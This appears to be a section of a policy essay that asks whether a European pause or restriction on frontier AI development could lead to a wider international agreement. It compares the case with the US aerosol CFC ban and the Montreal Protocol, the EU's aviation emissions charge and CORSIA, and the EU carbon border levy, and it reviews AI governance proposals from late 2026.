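A rival with an enmity of 0.2 would overtake only if its system were more than 80% as likely to be safe as the leader's. At 0.9, the figure is only 10%, so a hostile rival would accept a great deal of danger to win. A rival that doesn't believe in the danger would overtake in either case. Mark Zuckerberg replied to Amodei in September that competition already encourages laboratories to build safely, which suggests that not every leading developer sees the risks as Grace does.

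Europe can't offer this kind of reassurance by restraining its own developers, because OpenAI worries about Google and Anthropic, and the US government worries about China. European rules could reduce the pressure among these rivals only if they applied to several of the leaders at once. Conditions on sales or on access to chips might do that.

### Chips and ideas that wait

Suppose every developer agreed not to train larger models for a year, while chip factories kept running. If the supply of compute grew fourfold in that time, the first training run after the pause could be four times as large as the last one before it. Developers would have reached that size by then without the pause, so if progress depended only on compute, they would recover the whole delay. Progress would also come in one large jump, with no intermediate models for outside testers to study first.

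Some progress can't be stored. Developers learn from the failures of each new model, use it in their research, and earn money from it to buy more chips. The delay that remains is therefore

**lasting delay = length of pause × share of progress that cannot happen during it**

If 40% of progress depended on having new models, a 12-month pause would leave a lasting delay of about five months, but nobody has measured that share. American stem cell research recovered between 2004 and 2007 without an obvious burst of catch-up output. However, the federal limits lasted until 2009, so that recovery doesn't show what happens when a restriction ends.

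A pause in Europe alone would leave few chips or ideas unused, because companies could rent or sell their chips to developers elsewhere, and foreign researchers would keep using and publishing new ideas. Withholding ASML's machines would prevent chips from accumulating, though developers would keep finding more efficient ways to use the ones they had. ASML might keep building machines while deliveries were stopped and ship them afterwards, but chipmakers would need time and space to install them, so compute would recover more slowly than after a pause in training.

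## When a first move leads to a wider agreement

A European restriction would have a much larger effect if other governments adopted it too. Displacement would then be negative, meaning that AI development outside Europe would also slow. Even a small first move could matter, since most of the effect would come from the agreement that followed.

A first move can help bring about a wider agreement by showing that a rule is workable, which weakens the argument that it would ruin an industry. It can also give companies that already follow the rule a reason to want it applied to their foreign rivals, and it can threaten other countries with an outcome they would like even less than an agreement. All three effects contributed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

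### The American aerosol ban and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light.

American shoppers and companies reacted before the government did. In 1975 the consumer products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and others followed. CFC emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41% before any federal ban, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). On 15 October 1978 the United States ended the production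 of CFCs for most aerosols, with exceptions for products such as some inhalers. Sweden had decided on a ban that January, and Canada, Norway and Denmark soon did the same, according to Today in Conservation's *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)* (2018).

The larger European countries rejected the American approach. In 1980 the European Community capped its capacity to produce CFCs and called for a 30% cut in their use in aerosols. But its producers had spare capacity, so they could still make more CFCs than before. Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on supplying spray-can makers.

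Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, estimate that DuPont and other American producers lost about 20% of the world market to the aerosol ban. The ban left them with too many factories, and real CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade. It delayed the growth of CFC use, but by the mid-1980s rising use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the fall in aerosols.

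The first move also didn't lead quickly to an agreement. In the early 1980s scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont had spent about $70 million on research into substitutes in the late 1970s (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*). It then stopped funding this work because customers would not buy expensive alternatives while CFCs were available.

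In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, much larger than anyone had predicted. Strict American rules also became more likely. Pielke explains in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress's 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act compelled regulators to act on ozone even if the science was uncertain. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

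DuPont had good commercial reasons to support a treaty. It would cover DuPont's European competitors and would probably be milder than a purely American law. It would also create a market for substitutes, which only a few large companies could make and which DuPont expected to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. European producers feared that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough.

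Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It committed them to halving production of certain CFCs from the 1986 level by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

Much of the treaty's success came from later changes. In March 1988 DuPont's chairman said the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. A scientific panel then found that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after the chairman's statement, DuPont promised to stop making the most damaging CFCs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries. The treaty has since halted 99% of world production of the chemicals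 it covers, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

Maxwell and Briscoe think the treaty needed public pressure, scientific evidence and the prospect of profit. They think it is too simple to credit a new environmental awareness, as diplomats did, or to say that companies just followed the science, as the companies did. Falkner gives more weight to the companies' control of technology, especially after 1987, when governments could tighten the treaty only as substitutes became available.

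None of them specifies how much the aerosol ban contributed to the treaty. The timing suggests the ban was not enough by itself, since American producers had already lost their aerosol business by 1980 and DuPont did not support a treaty until six years later. But the ban had shown that people could do without CFCs in one of their main uses. It also meant that American companies had less to lose from a treaty than European ones, and that American diplomats were asking other countries to do what their own country had already done. The ban probably made the treaty come sooner and go further, though the ozone hole might have led to one anyway.

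### The EU's charge on foreign airlines

From January 2012 the EU applied its emissions trading scheme to every flight to or from its airports. A Chinese airline flying from Beijing to Paris needed permits for the whole journey, including the part over China and Russia.

The EU acted because the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for aviation emissions since 1997, had not set a binding limit. The EU offered to exempt flights from countries that took equivalent measures. Airlines also got most of their permits free, so the permits would have added only a few euros to the price of a long-haul ticket.

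Foreign governments objected mainly to paying Europe for emissions outside European airspace. The EU's highest court had upheld the law in December 2011, but they still objected. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission and held back orders from Airbus, the European aircraft manufacturer. India also told its airlines not to comply. In February 2012, more than 20 governments met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transportation secretary to stop American airlines from complying. Airbus and several European airlines asked their own governments for a compromise.

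In November 2012, before airlines had to hand over any permits, the European Commission proposed suspending the charge for flights to and from other continents. Flights within Europe stayed in the scheme. The EU has since extended the suspension several times.

ICAO adopted a global scheme, CORSIA, in October 2016. Airlines offset only the industry's emissions above a baseline, by paying for emission cuts elsewhere. The baseline is now 85% of 2019 emissions. Participation is voluntary until 2027, and China and India did not volunteer. From 2021 to 2023 airlines had nothing to offset, because the pandemic had kept emissions below the baseline.

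CORSIA costs airlines far less than full European permits would. If emissions are at their 2019 level, airlines have to offset 15% of them. At an illustrative price of $20 per offset, that costs them $3 per tonne emitted. At an illustrative $80 per permit, buying European permits for every tonne would cost almost 27 times as much.

This difference helps explain how a threat that the EU had failed to carry out could still lead to an agreement. On cost alone, airlines are better off with an agreement if

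**cost of the agreement < chance of the threatened measure × its cost**

With these prices, CORSIA is the better option for airlines even if they see only a 4% chance that the EU will bring back the full charge. A weak threat can therefore lead to an agreement, though probably a weak one. The EU's law very likely sped up the talks, since ICAO agreed on a scheme within four years of the suspension after making little progress in the previous 15. Airlines also preferred one global scheme to different rules in each region.

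### The EU's carbon border levy

The EU chose an easier target for its next attempt. Its carbon border levy applies to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, and since January 2026 importers have owed money for the emissions from making these goods. The importers are based in the EU, so a foreign government cannot order them not to pay, as China did with its airlines. Roughly,

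**levy = emissions × (EU carbon price − carbon price already paid abroad)**

Suppose making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the EU carbon price is €80 per tonne. If the country of origin has no carbon price, the importer owes €160, all of which goes to Europe. If that country charges €30 per tonne, its own treasury gets €60 and Europe gets €100. The levy therefore rewards foreign governments for pricing carbon themselves.

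The incentive is strongest for countries that sell a lot to Europe. Turkey, which sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for an emissions trading scheme. Britain already had one, and in 2025 it agreed with the EU to work towards linking their schemes, partly to spare its exporters the levy. The levy very probably influenced both decisions, though Turkey also wants to join the EU and Britain used to be part of the EU's scheme.

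The evidence that the levy led to carbon pricing is weaker for larger economies. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, but it had been testing carbon markets since 2013, long before the EU proposed the levy. A country that sells only 5% of its steel to Europe would also have to charge producers for the other 95% under a single national carbon price. Its steelmakers could instead send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

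The levy is also still very small. The EU is phasing it in until 2034, and in 2026 importers pay only 2.5% of the full amount, or about €4 in the example above. Foreign governments have so far responded mainly to the higher charges they expect later. They have also resisted the levy. Russia challenged it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025, and that August the EU promised the United States more flexibility in applying it.

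### The proposals for AI in late 2026

On 21 September 2026, five days after von der Leyen's speech on pacing the frontier, the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

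Leaders from 20 countries and von der Leyen signed the appeal at first. By 25 September the number of countries had risen to 26, without the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). It had reached about 30 by early November. By then Norway was urging the EU to concentrate on concrete results, as Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026) reported. The first signatories included the Dutch and German leaders, whose countries could use ASML's chipmaking machines and their mirrors as leverage, but the appeal does not mention chips.

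Other proposals followed. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and leading AI companies met in Paris on 9 November and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and share warnings about serious incidents. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and several European campaign groups have asked EU leaders to support it.

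Britain wants to secure an agreement called the Manchester Compact when it chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public without helping bad actors. According to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026), the government plans to seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law. The United States regulated CFCs at home first, but Britain is taking the reverse order, so it will have no domestic rule to show that the idea works.

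The G20 makes decisions by consensus, so the United States could block the compact. In September 2026, while the United States held the chair, G20 ministers adopted very different principles. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) calls on members to preserve national sovereignty over technology policy, rely on existing law where possible and consider what they lose by delaying adoption. It supports international cooperation provided that participation is voluntary. Jiji Press's *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* summarised the result as a call to avoid rules that hinder innovation.

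Donald Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking an international agreement anyway. But Trump has been more open to talks with China. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements.

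### What an AI agreement still lacks

The AI Act has partly shown that safety rules are workable. The leading American developers have been subject to it since August 2025 and still sell in Europe. But Uuk also cites a *New York Times* investigation that called the Act a cautionary tale because of its delays and weak enforcement. Even perfect enforcement would show only that developers can afford testing. The aerosol ban showed that an industry could give up a product, but no government has yet shown that a leading AI company can slow down and stay in business.

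Some companies want limits that also apply to their rivals, as the response to Amodei's September essay showed, but European law doesn't seem to be the reason. The Act covers every company that sells in Europe, so it doesn't particularly disadvantage Anthropic against OpenAI or Google, whereas the aerosol ban cost American companies sales that European ones kept. Any developers that find the Act a burden might also ask Washington to get it weakened, as the airlines did in 2012, rather than ask for it to apply everywhere.

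DuPont could also expect to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs. An AI developer that slows down has nothing more profitable to sell in the meantime, although a company in the lead might benefit if everyone stopped where they were. Rivals could suspect it of seeking that advantage, much as European producers suspected DuPont of seeking a commercial one.

The main thing missing is a credible threat. The EU can threaten to recall models from its market but has not used that power, and in late September the Commission had still not decided whether to tighten its rules. It worried about the economic and political consequences if other countries did not follow. Neither the Finnish and Norwegian appeal nor the Manchester Compact includes a penalty for countries that stay away.

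Congress could pose a more serious threat to American developers. In July 2026 members of both parties in the House introduced a bill for federal oversight of frontier AI, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). In November the Democrats won both chambers, and voter surveys suggested that concerns about AI and data centres had helped them. Uuk reports that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact, hoping these results will make Trump more willing to negotiate. If developers came to expect strict American rules, they might prefer an international agreement that also covered Chinese companies, as DuPont preferred a treaty that covered ICI and Atochem. European officials could then offer the AI Act and its tests as a starting point, but the pressure to agree would come mostly from Washington.

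Another problem is how long a wider agreement can take. Nine years passed between the American aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol, and nine between the EU's airline charge and the start of CORSIA. Even if training compute only doubled each year, it would grow about 500-fold in nine years. The proposals of 2026 call for testing, disclosure and human control, but they would also need a new provision to slow development directly, because they do not limit how fast companies may build more capable models.
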